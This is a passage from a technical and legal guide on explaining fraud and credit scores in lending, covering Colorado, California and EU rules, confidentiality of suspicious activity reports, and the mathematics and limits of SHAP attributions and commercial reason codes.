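Colorado's attorney general adopted implementing rules on November 19, 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article about recruitment, quotes a presumption from the rules that will matter to any lender with a review queue. If a company looks at a system's score of a person before or during the decision, the score is presumed to have materially influenced that decision. The company can rebut this with evidence that the decision maker independently examined substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the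 decision maker decided against the system's output also helps.

An underwriter who called the applicant, read the other applications and wrote down what she found could probably supply that evidence, but one who wrote only "declined, high score" could not. The August draft of the rules had a similar presumption for outputs that set a threshold, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026). An automatic decline for scores above 800 fits that description well, and it leaves no human review to cite.

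Customers who ask for more information must get it within 15 days. If they request a human review, the company has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 to finish the review. According to Staney, AI "may not assist" in the review. That is hard to reconcile with the reviewer's need to understand the principal factors, because only software can calculate attributions for a large model. Showing the reviewer the attributions saved on the day of the original decision would seem to meet both requirements, but asking a language model to reassess the file would not.

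The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required customers to be told more than the statute does. If a risk score was a principal reason for a decision, the notice had to state the score and identify the personal data behind it. One of the draft's examples is a tenant who has to pay a larger deposit because she scored 82 out of 100 for risk of future property damage. The department revised the draft before adopting it, so lenders need to check the final wording.

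PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules also cover decisions about existing loans and specify when a company may decline a request for human review. It is less certain how soon the rules will affect lenders. Staney writes that, as of December 3, they were adopted but not yet final, and a court order had suspended enforcement until two weeks after a ruling in a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The attorney general's department said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, criticised this promise on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce because it does not bind future enforcement.

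California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but have a higher threshold. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), they apply only where a system decides without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules might therefore cover a lender whose reviewers cannot interpret the fraud score.

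### When one score does both jobs

The fraud score of 720 in the hypothetical application sends the file to a reviewer, who checks whether the applicant is genuine. The score may also affect whether he gets the loan. Colorado's statute does not specify how to treat a score that does both.

A lender would argue that everything it does with a fraud model is an activity relating to fraud prevention, and those words are broad enough to support the argument. An applicant would reply that the decision was about a loan, which the law plainly covers, and that a lender could otherwise avoid the law by renaming its credit model. The lender's case looks strongest when the score only triggers a check and the result of that check decides the application. Its case looks weakest when an underwriter finds no fraud but still offers a smaller loan because the score of 720 makes her uneasy, since she is then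 using the score to judge credit risk.

A fraud score may partly reflect credit risk. Suppose a lender has few confirmed frauds to learn from, so it labels every loan whose first payment never arrives as fraudulent. Some of those borrowers lied about who they were, but others lost their jobs, so a model trained on these labels partly predicts repayment. The model analyst should find out how the lender defined fraud before writing any explanation, because the list of features will not show it.

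When a US lender refuses a loan, it gains little from winning the argument that an exclusion from Colorado's requirements applies, because Regulation B requires a notice with reasons anyway. Adding Colorado's required information to that notice seems cheaper than defending a doubtful exclusion.

### Credit scoring and fraud detection in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a similar division. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness or setting their credit score, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The list also includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

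A system used purely to detect fraud in loan applications is exempt from the duties that high-risk status places on the companies that supply and use a system. Under those duties, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly, understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard it when necessary. Anyone significantly harmed by a decision based on such a system can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

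The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

The scope of the fraud-detection exception is also uncertain. One of the Act's recitals, which guide interpretation without overriding the articles, mentions only fraud-detection systems "provided for by Union law", but the list itself has no such condition. If a lender buys a fraud detector and starts using the score to assess creditworthiness, it may turn the product into a high-risk system and take on the supplier's duties as well as its own.

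The exception also does not affect other European laws. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions still apply. If the fraud score was used in the creditworthiness assessment, so do the Consumer Credit Directive's rights to an explanation and a review.

### What a lender may not reveal

US banks must report many suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network by filing a suspicious activity report. Federal law prohibits a bank and its staff from disclosing the report or any information that would reveal its existence. This protects the investigation, because a suspect who learns of a report can move the money or destroy records.

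The facts behind a report are not secret in the way the report itself is. A bank that reported an applicant for using false payroll records can still tell him that it could not verify his income, as long as it does not reveal the report. So confidentiality rarely conflicts with the duty to give principal reasons, but it affects the wording. "We suspect you of fraud" arguably comes closer to revealing a report than "we could not verify your income", because banks file reports when they suspect a crime.

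Colorado's law requires a company to tell customers when it withholds legally protected information, and that notice might itself alert a suspect. The law's provision on fraud controls avoids this by removing any duty to make a disclosure that federal law prohibits.

In the United Kingdom, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes "tipping off" an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. Staff at banks and other regulated firms commit it if they disclose that someone has made a report, or that an investigation is under way or being considered, and the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. A remark on the telephone can be enough, so an employee who explains a delayed loan to a customer by saying "the fraud team has referred this" is taking a serious risk, even if she only means to help.

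### Do detailed reasons teach fraudsters?

Even where no report exists, lenders worry that a fraudster will use the reasons for one refusal to improve the next application. This is plausible, but some reasons would help him more than others. If he reads that his phone number appeared on other applications, he can buy another SIM card. If he reads that his bank account was too new, he has to wait or obtain an older one, which takes longer or costs more. Exact thresholds would help him most, because he could stop just short of them.

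Revealing scores is risky for the same reason. Someone who gets 720 on the first attempt and 610 on the second can work out which change helped, which is more than they would learn from being told only that the application failed.

The opposing worry is that vague reasons make the lender's mistakes harder to challenge. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, argued in a comment on Colorado's draft rules, which appears as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, that people need to know the grounds for a decision before they can investigate what may be wrong with it. Colorado lets customers correct inaccurate personal data but not the score calculated from it, so the right is of little use to someone who does not know which data affected the score.

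A fraudster who submitted five applications from one phone also knows that he did so, even if he doesn't know that the model counted it against him. An honest applicant who was given a recycled number last month knows about neither the earlier applications nor their effect on the score. Honest applicants may also be the larger group, as in the account-opening example. These are strong reasons to name the fact that counted against an applicant. Thresholds, weights and details of the other applications can stay private, since Regulation B does not require their disclosure and the other applicants have a claim to privacy too.

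### Two texts from one record

The reviewer and the customer should get separate explanations, because the reviewer needs much of what the customer should not receive. To test the suspicion, she has to see exact values and the other applications with the same phone number. The customer needs to know what counted against him, how to challenge it, and what rights he has. A single explanation would either leave out evidence the reviewer needs or show the customer other people's data and how the lender's controls work.

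The texts can differ in detail but must give the same reasons for the refusal. The safest method is to write both from one record of the score, the attributions and the reviewer's findings, and to keep that record. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer application records for 25 months, and Colorado will require records of compliance for at least three years.

Banks should store suspicious activity reports separately and keep any mention of them out of the reviewer's notes, which a customer might later obtain through a data request or a lawsuit. Customer service staff should use the customer's version to answer questions, because an employee reading aloud from the reviewer's screen could accidentally disclose another applicant's details or the existence of a report.

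## What the mathematics of attribution lets an analyst say

The record behind both texts contains three attributions: 315 points for the phone number on four other applications (A), 210 for the nine-day-old bank account (B), and 75 for the gap between stated income and payroll deposits (C). From these, an analyst can say that "A accounts for a little over half of the rise from 120 to 720". Without A, the score would have been 290, not the 405 that many readers would infer from that sentence.

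### Contribution and removal

The Shapley calculation has already produced the scores the analyst needs here, each with one feature reset to its values in the reference group.

| Feature | Attribution | Score without it | Fall in score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, phone number | 315 | 290 | 430 | Approved automatically |
| B, new account | 210 | 400 | 320 | Approved automatically |
| C, income gap | 75 | 620 | 100 | Still in review |

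The three falls add up to 850, although the application scored only 600 points above the reference. Most of the excess comes from the 200 points that the model adds when A and B occur together. Removing either feature removes those points, so both falls include all 200, whereas SHAP assigns half to each feature.

"Contributed most" and "would have changed the outcome" are therefore different claims. Both are true of A. B contributed a third less than A, but the lender would also have approved the application automatically without it. Even if a reviewer resolved C by reconciling the income figures completely, the application would still score 620.

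Even the 290 is an average over the phone counts in the reference group. If the applicant proves that all four matches are errors, the analyst should set the count to zero and rescore the application.

### The same applicant against two groups

Attributions also depend on who is in the reference group. Suppose the analyst picks a group whose members all have nine-day-old accounts but otherwise resemble the original group. The reference score rises from 120 to 220. A now adds 400 points if it comes before C and 430 if it comes after, so its attribution is 415. C's attribution is 85 and B's is zero, though neither the application nor the model has changed.

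Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same effect in a simulation of credit applications. Their model declined the riskiest 20%, and they compared each declined applicant with two sets of 50 people who had only just passed. One set was drawn at random, and the other contained the people whose records the model's decision trees most often sorted together with the applicant's.

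One declined applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of her credit limit. The attributions below are in log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of no default.

| | Random near-passing group | Most similar near-passing group |
|---|---|---|
| Members with an overdue account | 54% | 100% |
| Average share of credit limit used | 53% | 27% |
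| Attribution to overdue accounts | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Attribution to revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Attribution to length of credit history | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap to explain | 1.76 | 1.75 |

When she is compared with the random group, her overdue account is the main reason, and her use of revolving credit is unremarkable because the others use just as much. Everyone in the similar group also has an overdue account, so her heavier use of revolving credit stands out. A lender would list revolving credit first in its letter if it used the similar group, but would never mention it if it used the random group.

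Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was so large. Switching comparison groups changed the leading reason in 32% of all the simulated refusals. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed it in only about 7%, so the choice of group mattered more than the model's errors. Regulation B's commentary accepts a comparison with people at or slightly above the passing score, but both groups fit that description.

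The 0.40 for credit history counted against this applicant even though her oldest account was more than 24 years old. The simulation was designed so that a short history lowers the risk of people who use much of their credit, so her long history raised her risk. Giving "length of credit history" as a reason would describe the model accurately but still confuse her.

A fixed reference value can mislead even more. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value for fraud and other risk models. One version sets absent features to zero. If the software does this with account age in days, it compares a nine-day-old account with one opened today, so B almost disappears from the explanation.

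The best comparison group depends on the reviewer's question. If she wants to know why the application reached her, the natural comparison is with applications that scored just under 600. The gap to explain is then little more than 120 points, and the figures of 315, 210 and 75 no longer apply. So the screen should name the group, for example "compared with applications that narrowly passed".

### Fields that have to move together

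SHAP has the model score many records that mix the applicant's values with other people's, and some of these records are impossible. A credit file may list a balance, a limit and the share of the limit in use, which is the balance divided by the limit. If the software replaces the balance and leaves the other two, the model scores a file that nobody could have. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by treating the three fields as a single group and replacing them together.

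The invented application has a similar link, since C may mostly repeat B. The analyst can treat the two as one feature called "new account with little payroll history". This feature adds 400 points when it enters after A and 170 when it enters before A, so its attribution is the average, 285. That is close to A's 315, and it gives a fairer picture than a list that puts A far ahead of two lesser reasons.

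Here 285 is also the sum of the separate attributions to B and C, but the analyst usually cannot get a group's attribution by adding those of its features. If a model adds points only when three features occur together, SHAP gives each feature a third of those points. If two of the features are grouped, the group gets half the points, although their separate shares add up to two thirds. So the software has to form the groups before it calculates the attributions.

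Grouping loses detail, because a large attribution to "revolving credit" does not show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low. The lender still has to work that out before it writes a specific reason.

### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

Many related features have no exact formula connecting them, and the analyst then has to decide how to fill in the "absent" ones. The interventional method, also called marginal, draws their values from the reference group, ignoring the features that are present. The conditional method draws them from cases that resemble the applicant on the features that are present.

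Suppose a model adds 300 points for a new bank account and ignores how long the applicant has been a customer, but in practice every new customer has a new account. With the interventional method, account age gets all 300 points. With the conditional method, learning that the applicant is a new customer raises the expected score by 300, because it implies a new account. Each feature then adds 300 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each gets 150.

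*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the first method "true to the model" and the second "true to the data". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) says the two agree only when the features are independent, which is rare in an application file.

The interventional method looks safer for a refusal letter. A lender may name only factors that its system scored, and the conditional method could put how long the applicant has been a customer in the letter although the model never used it. The interventional method also has some experimental support. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) reports a test with a model of loan defaults, in which hypothetical applicants changed the features that each method ranked highest. Changes based on interventional values reduced the predicted risk far more than changes based on conditional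 values.

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out that the interventional method is weak because it creates unrealistic records. It may combine a nine-day-old account with someone else's five years of payroll deposits. The model's training data contained no such case, so its score there is close to a guess, and the attributions are calculated partly from that score.

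Analysts may be using this method without having chosen it. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, apply it by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). The lender's record of the decision should include this setting alongside the reference group.

### An attribution is not a measure of evidence

Both methods divide a score among the features. Sudjianto and Burakov propose a different measure, conditional weight of evidence, for how much a feature reveals about the applicant.

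In their example, people who match an applicant on everything except revolving credit have a 10% chance of default. Once the lender also takes her revolving credit into account, the figure is 20%. The odds of default have gone from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 4, a factor of 2.25. The natural logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81, and that is the weight of evidence her revolving credit supplies. In general, for a group of fields *j* in a record *x*,

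$$W_j(x)=\operatorname{logit}P(\text{default}\mid x)-\operatorname{logit}P(\text{default}\mid x_{-j})$$

where logit means the log odds and *x*<sub>−*j*</sub> is the record without those fields. The formula contains no approved applicant for comparison, and the result does not predict what would happen if she paid off her balance.

For the declined applicant with the overdue account, the weight of evidence was 2.01 for overdue accounts and 1.05 for revolving credit. These values don't depend on which reference group the lender uses. Both were evidence of default, even though one of the two comparisons gave revolving credit a slightly negative attribution.

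The measure also shows why attributions are a poor way to count warning signs. If a file records the same missed payment in two fields, each field has zero conditional evidence because the other already supplies the information, but SHAP can still credit both. *MinShap* (2026) makes the general point that a feature can have a positive Shapley value yet add nothing once the other features are known.

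Sudjianto and Burakov could calculate the true evidence because they had written the simulation. A real lender has to estimate it, and their best method had typical errors of 0.09 to 0.18. That is accurate enough for overdue accounts but too imprecise for instalment debt, where most of the true values were about the size of the error. A fraud team would find the estimate even harder because it has few confirmed frauds to learn from. In most cases it should probably leave claims about strength of evidence to the reviewer, who can look at the other four applications.

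### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Researchers have also proved limits on what anyone can learn from attributions. Two invented models that use only the phone count show the main problem. The first adds 315 points as soon as a phone number appears on one other application, while the second adds them only when it appears on four. An applicant with four matches gets an attribution of 315 from either model when compared with people whose numbers appear nowhere else. If one of those matches is a mistake, the first model's score stays the same and the second's falls by 315.

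Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness, another name for local accuracy: the attributions add up to the score minus the reference score.
- Linearity: if a model simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own effect would get alone.

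For any SHAP attribution of a feature and any way the score might respond to small changes in that feature, a rich enough class of models contains one with both. Someone who sees only the attributions therefore has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing about whether increasing the feature's value would raise the score, or whether the score would respond at all.

The tests also covered neural networks trained on real data, including a credit approval dataset. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case did much better on some of the tabular datasets and failed on others.

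Attributions do reveal how a linear model responds to changes, so the theorem is of little concern to a lender with a simple scorecard. Its formal statement assumes that the models can represent piecewise linear functions, as neural networks can. Many fraud models are collections of decision trees, whose scores move in steps, but the phone example involves only steps and shows the same difficulty. Even where the theorem applies, it remains true by definition that A received 315 of the 600 points under a stated rule and reference group.

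Most importantly, the analyst can still test a change by running the model again. Checking what would happen with three matches instead of four takes only one new score. Broader questions take many more. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 scores would detect, more than 90% of the time, whether small changes to a set of ten features can noticeably move the output of a fairly smooth model.

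A second theorem applies when the lender retrains its model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider two strongly correlated features, such as income and the debt-to-income ratio. If two equally good models are trained on the same data with different random starting points, one may rely more on income and the other more on the ratio. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between them, so it is not stable. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves some pairs of features unordered. The researchers verified the proof with Lean, a proof checker.

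A refusal letter could cite income under one training run and debt under the next. Caraker and colleagues call this a coin flip, which is accurate when the two features matter equally. In their test with effects of 1.5 and 0.5, the order never flipped, however strong the correlation. The theorem mainly concerns rankings across all cases, although they argue that explanations of single cases are at least as unstable.

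One proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models, average their attributions and report near-equal features as tied. This is a good way to discover which features are interchangeable, but it is a doubtful basis for a letter explaining a lender's decision, because at least 24 of those models had no part in the decision. Regulation B requires the lender to give the factors that its system actually scored. A lender could instead explain the model it used and group two features if tests show that their order is arbitrary.

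SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a theorem about what a reader can infer from methods with both properties. Caraker and colleagues also misdescribe this earlier theorem as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist.

### Three measures of faithfulness

If attributions can mislead, an obvious response is to test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model did with this case. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the result depends on the test. Three of the measures they examine are:

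- **Infidelity**: change the inputs, use the attributions to predict how much the score will fall, and average the squared errors. Lower is better.
- **Sufficiency**: keep only the features that the explanation names, and see how far the score falls. Lower is better, because the named features should be enough to produce the score.
- **Comprehensiveness**: remove the named features and see how far the score falls. Higher is better, because the score should depend on them.

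In one example, a model with four features gives a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different attributions to the features, and each lists the two features with its highest attributions.

| Attributions | Features named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
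| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is best on one measure. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but features 1 and 2 on their own produce a score of only 1. Any two of the measures rank at least one pair of explanations in the table in opposite orders.

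The invented fraud score gives a milder result. Among explanations that name two features, A and B do best on both sufficiency (the score falls by 100) and comprehensiveness (it falls by 550). SHAP does worse on infidelity. If the test removes one feature at a time, the ideal attributions are 430, 320 and 100, the falls in the first table. The SHAP values miss these by 115, 110 and 25, for an average squared error of 8,650. They miss because this version of the test rewards predictions about removal, while SHAP values are shares of a total, not because SHAP miscalculated anything.

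Shanklin and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. A list of two features could mean that the score depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and the list doesn't show which. "Faithful" has no definite meaning until someone decides what the explanation is meant to show, and that decision has to be based on the explanation's purpose. A vendor's statement that its reason codes are faithful is therefore of little use unless it names the measure of faithfulness.

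### A US bank's procedure for choosing reasons

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for adverse action notices, and for which the bank later filed a patent application. It has four steps:

1. Combine related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose an approved profile as the reference.
3. Calculate each factor's Shapley value for the log odds of default, with that one profile in place of a reference group.
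4. Name the factors with the largest values as the principal reasons.

Shanklin and colleagues worked out which test of faithfulness the bank's procedure implicitly passes. The test resets many combinations of factors to their reference values and measures how closely the fall in the score correlates with the number of reset factors that the notice names. For a fixed number of reasons, the bank's procedure always chooses the notice with the highest correlation. They then asked which parts of this test the legal setting can justify.

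An analyst can justify comparing the applicant with a reference close to the standard for approval. The lender has to explain in the notice why it refused the applicant instead of approving her, and applicants are supposed to learn where they fell short. One of Regulation B's accepted methods also uses people at or just above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor, which probably describes someone well above the minimum.

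This narrows the choice but does not settle it, because Sudjianto and Burakov's two groups were both close to the cutoff and still produced different leading reasons. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference near the cutoff "in the direction of the denied applicant", which seems to favour the similar group, but Sudjianto and Burakov treat the choice as a policy decision for the lender.

The setting does not determine how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of credit raise the log odds by 4, but only in combination, while overdue debts add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value gives the short history and the high use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names overdue debts and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the use would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender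 had the applicant's credit use wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by how much the score changes when each one is removed would solve this case but fail in another. If a model adds a single penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the score unchanged. The ranking would then credit neither factor, and the notice could omit the penalty altogether. Regulation B requires the principal reasons but doesn't specify how to divide a joint effect, so a lender has to choose a rule and be ready to defend it.

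The analysis assumes that the model and its threshold made the decision alone. In a review band the lender has more freedom, at least in what it shows its own staff. The reviewer's screen can show both each feature's share of the score and the score without that feature, which takes only one extra calculation per feature. She can then see that removing either A or B alone would have kept the application from reaching her, and that removing C would not.

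## Reason codes in use and tests of the methods behind them

Commercial fraud systems usually show reviewers reason codes rather than raw attributions. A reason code is a standard phrase tied to one or more features, such as "phone number used on other applications". Reviewers don't have to decipher feature names, but several choices by the vendor or lender affect what they read.

### From attributions to a short list

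For the invented application, a lender could proceed as follows:

1. Group features that describe the same thing. The new account (B) and the overlapping income gap (C) form one group. A larger model might count applications per phone number over a day, a week and a month, and those counts belong together too.
2. Attach a code and a phrase to each group, here "phone number used on other applications" and "new bank account with little payroll history".
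3. Rank the groups by how much they raised the score. The phone number comes first with 315 points and the account group second with 285.
4. Set a cut-off. If a group needs at least a tenth of the 600-point rise, both qualify.
5. Remove duplicates. Two groups sometimes share a phrase, and the reviewer needs to read it only once.
6. Show the first three or four phrases. In this case there are only two.

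If the lender had skipped the first step, C's 75 points would also have passed the cut-off, and the reviewer would have seen three reasons based on little more than two facts.

Grouping also reduces the computation needed. Sudjianto and Burakov sorted the inputs of their simulated credit model into six groups, so exact Shapley values for an applicant compared with one reference case require only 64 model scores (2<sup>6</sup>).

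*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by the nonprofit FinRegLab and Stanford researchers, reports that lenders often automate the step from features to phrases but use their own judgement to decide what the phrases should tell the applicant. Lenders often grouped features even for older, simpler models. Even for a small model, a short list of reasons can leave out much of what moved the score. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examined a credit risk model with only 17 features. Across all cases, the top five features accounted for 67.4% of the total attribution, and it took eight to reach 80%.

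FICO and MaxMind have both published accounts of how their own products produce reasons. These accounts are good evidence of how the companies designed the products, but much weaker evidence of how well those products work.

### How FICO's Reason Reporter works

FICO, the US credit-scoring company, dates its card fraud system Falcon to 1992. Falcon scores payments with a neural network, and a component called Reason Reporter gives the reasons for high scores. According to FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*, the company filed a patent for Reason Reporter in 1996. That patent is almost certainly Titan's *Fast explanations of scored observations*, which HNC Software filed that year and FICO acquired when the two companies merged.

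Most of the method's steps happen in advance. The software scores a large set of past transactions, preferably more than 1,000. For each input, such as the purchase amount, it sorts the transactions by that input's value and divides them into up to 20 bins. The average score in each bin is its expected score. The system's designers write phrases for the bins, but may skip bins with low expected scores because approved payments don't need explaining. Neighbouring bins can share a phrase. In Titan's example, the riskiness of the shop type has five bins, and the top two share the phrase "high-risk store".

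When a new transaction arrives, the software looks up the right bin for each input and compares that bin's expected score with the transaction's actual score. The input whose expected score is closest becomes the first reason, the next closest the second, and so on. Titan's sample screen shows three reasons for a transaction that scored 699: its amount, the amounts of previous transactions and its location. The designers can also set a threshold that drops inputs whose expected scores are too far from the actual one.

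Reason Reporter was fast for 1996 because it only needed to look up values in a table. A common alternative replaced each input in turn with the population average and scored the transaction again, which meant 100 extra scores per transaction for a model with 100 inputs.

But the method handles combinations of features badly. Suppose the lender's past applications are the reference group, the three features in the invented application are unrelated, and each value has its own bin. The expected scores are then 320 for the phone number, 220 for the new account and 170 for the income gap. Ranked by closeness to the actual score of 720, the features are in the same order as with SHAP. But even the expected score for the phone number is 400 points too low, partly because no single bin reflects the 200 points that A and B add only when they occur together. A strict threshold would therefore leave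 this application with no reasons.

Reason Reporter finds the inputs whose values usually go with scores like the one being explained. It does not measure how the model used each input in that case, so an input that the model practically ignores could appear on the list because it is correlated with one that matters. That does little harm to a fraud analyst looking for somewhere to start, but it could make a refusal letter inaccurate.

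### MaxMind's multipliers

MaxMind's *Risk score reasons* describes a multiplier for each reason or set of reasons, the factor by which it raised or lowered the score. MaxMind shows a reason only if its multiplier is greater than 1.5 or less than 0.66, meaning that it raised the score by more than half or cut it by more than about a third. The screen marks increases in red with an upward arrow and reductions in green with a downward arrow.

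MaxMind's *minFraud API Responses*, the documentation for customers' programmers, contains this example:

| Multiplier | Reasons |
|---|---|
| 45 | The payment came from an anonymous IP address, and many different card issuer numbers had appeared at that address |
| 1.6 | The internet provider's risk, combined with the distance between the billing address and the IP address's location |
| 0.34 | The phone number's activity across MaxMind's network |

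The two reasons in the first row share a multiplier, so a reviewer cannot tell how much each contributed. Leaving their joint effect undivided may be better than splitting it using a rule she doesn't know about.

MaxMind's phrase "The Anonymous IP address raised the overall risk score" is careful in one respect, because it describes the score and leaves open whether the customer did anything wrong. Titan's patent suggests the phrase "The amount of the transaction is too high", which sounds like a verdict. However, a reviewer can do little with the phone number's "network activity", since the activity took place at other businesses and the phrase gives no details.

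A cut-off based on multipliers can also hide influences that are large in combination. If the multipliers are multiplied together, which the documentation does not specify, five influences of 1.4 each would raise a score more than fivefold without any of them appearing on the screen. The cut-off is also relative, so a multiplier of 1.6 would qualify whether it raised the chance of fraud from 1% to 1.6% or from 30% to 48%. MaxMind reduces this second problem by usually returning reasons only for medium- and high-risk transactions, so a reviewer who gets no reasons cannot conclude that nothing raised the score.

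The codes are fixed, but MaxMind warns that the explanatory text may change at any time. A lender that might have to reconstruct a decision months later should save both the code and the text the reviewer saw.

In a marketing post, MaxMind describes customers who averaged the multipliers over time and used them to trace attacks. They found a spike in the risk from email domains, caused by fake domains, and a spike in activity by IP addresses, caused by bots. Reasons could plausibly help find patterns across many cases in this way, but MaxMind doesn't compare these customers with fraud teams that lacked the multipliers.

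### Two dashboards for insurance fraud

Fraud experts at the insurer Achmea had been working from a score alone. Collaris and colleagues built two dashboards there that showed much more than a list of phrases. One of the three researchers worked for Achmea.

The feature dashboard was a table of the model's inputs for one sick-leave policy, sorted by contribution. A bar showed how far each feature had raised or lowered the score. The software calculated the bars by following the policy through every decision tree. For example, if the share of frauds among the training cases rose from 2% to 5% at a split on the length of the illness, that feature received 3 percentage points. The software summed these changes for each feature and averaged them over all the trees.

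A curve beside each bar showed how the score would change if only that feature's value changed. The dashboard also showed how each feature's values were distributed among fraudulent and genuine policies, so the expert could see whether this policy was unusual.

The rule dashboard presented the model's behaviour as a few if-then rules. The software created artificial policies similar to the real one and had the model score them. It then collected every rule in the trees that applied to the real policy, cut conditions that made little difference to predictions for the artificial policies, and removed duplicate and unimportant rules. A flow diagram linked the predicted class to the remaining rules and the rules to their conditions, with wider bands for more important ones. Because the rules simplify the model, the dashboard showed how faithful they were to the model.

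The five fraud experts who saw the results were very positive and preferred the rules, which they found clear and concise. They liked the curves less because most were almost flat. The model relied on many features in combination, so changing one at a time had little effect. The abstract claims that the dashboards dramatically speed up case filtering, but the paper gives no times or error rates.

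The dashboards also had two problems that a reviewer could easily miss. The company's systems had filled in some missing values with numbers such as 9999, which led to a rule that a policy was suspicious if the illness had lasted less than 50 years, as it had for every policy with a real value. The bars, the curves and the rules also identified different features as the most important. Neither the fraud experts nor the company's data scientists questioned this.

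### How often the methods agree

Most tests of explanation methods check whether two methods agree, whether one method gives the same answer twice, or whether it recovers an answer the researchers already know. These tests can expose a bad method before anyone relies on it, but showing that good explanations help a reviewer decide requires experiments with staff.

In an early test, FICO compared the top three reasons that Reason Reporter and LIME gave for a sample of high-scoring fraud cases, and had experts assess the results. The two methods gave the same three reasons in 11% of cases and shared two in 53%. FICO doesn't make clear whether the 53% includes the 11%, so the methods shared at most one reason in either 36% or 47% of cases.

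FICO blamed LIME for the differences. In one case with a short transaction history, LIME's main reason was the rate of declined PINs, although no PINs had been declined. In another, LIME's main reason was the rate of cash withdrawals over the past two days, although there was no evidence of any withdrawals. Reason Reporter's reasons in that case were high spending and a rapid series of authorisations.

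Errors like these can arise because LIME measures how sensitive the score is near the case. If declined PINs would have raised the score sharply, LIME can give them a large weight even though none occurred. Reason Reporter would rarely make this mistake, because most payments involve no declined PINs and get low scores. The bin for "none" therefore has a low expected score, which does not match a high score.

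These examples are persuasive, but the statistics only weakly support FICO's claim that its method is superior. FICO did not give the number of cases, and it compared a product it sells with a free alternative. Agreement between the two methods would not have shown that either was right, since both could be wrong about the same case.

Psychoula and colleagues, who worked for the security vendor OneSpan, tried to solve this by comparing explanations with a known answer, the overall weights of a logistic regression on a public set of card transactions. Overall weights don't necessarily apply to a single transaction, and the regression itself performed poorly. It scored 0.533 on a measure of how well a model separates fraud from genuine payments, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the researchers used SHAP on two models that look for unusual transactions without fraud labels, only four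 of the top ten features matched those from the regression. The explanations might have been wrong, or those models might just have used other features. Simulations such as Sudjianto and Burakov's provide a more reliable comparison.

When the researchers in the test switched the reference group from genuine to fraudulent transactions, explanations of the logistic regression and the single decision tree changed little. Explanations of random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, which are the types used in many fraud models, changed more.

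*Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) compared several ways to generate reasons for refusing a loan, including SHAP and a count of the points an applicant lost on each factor. The methods again gave different results.

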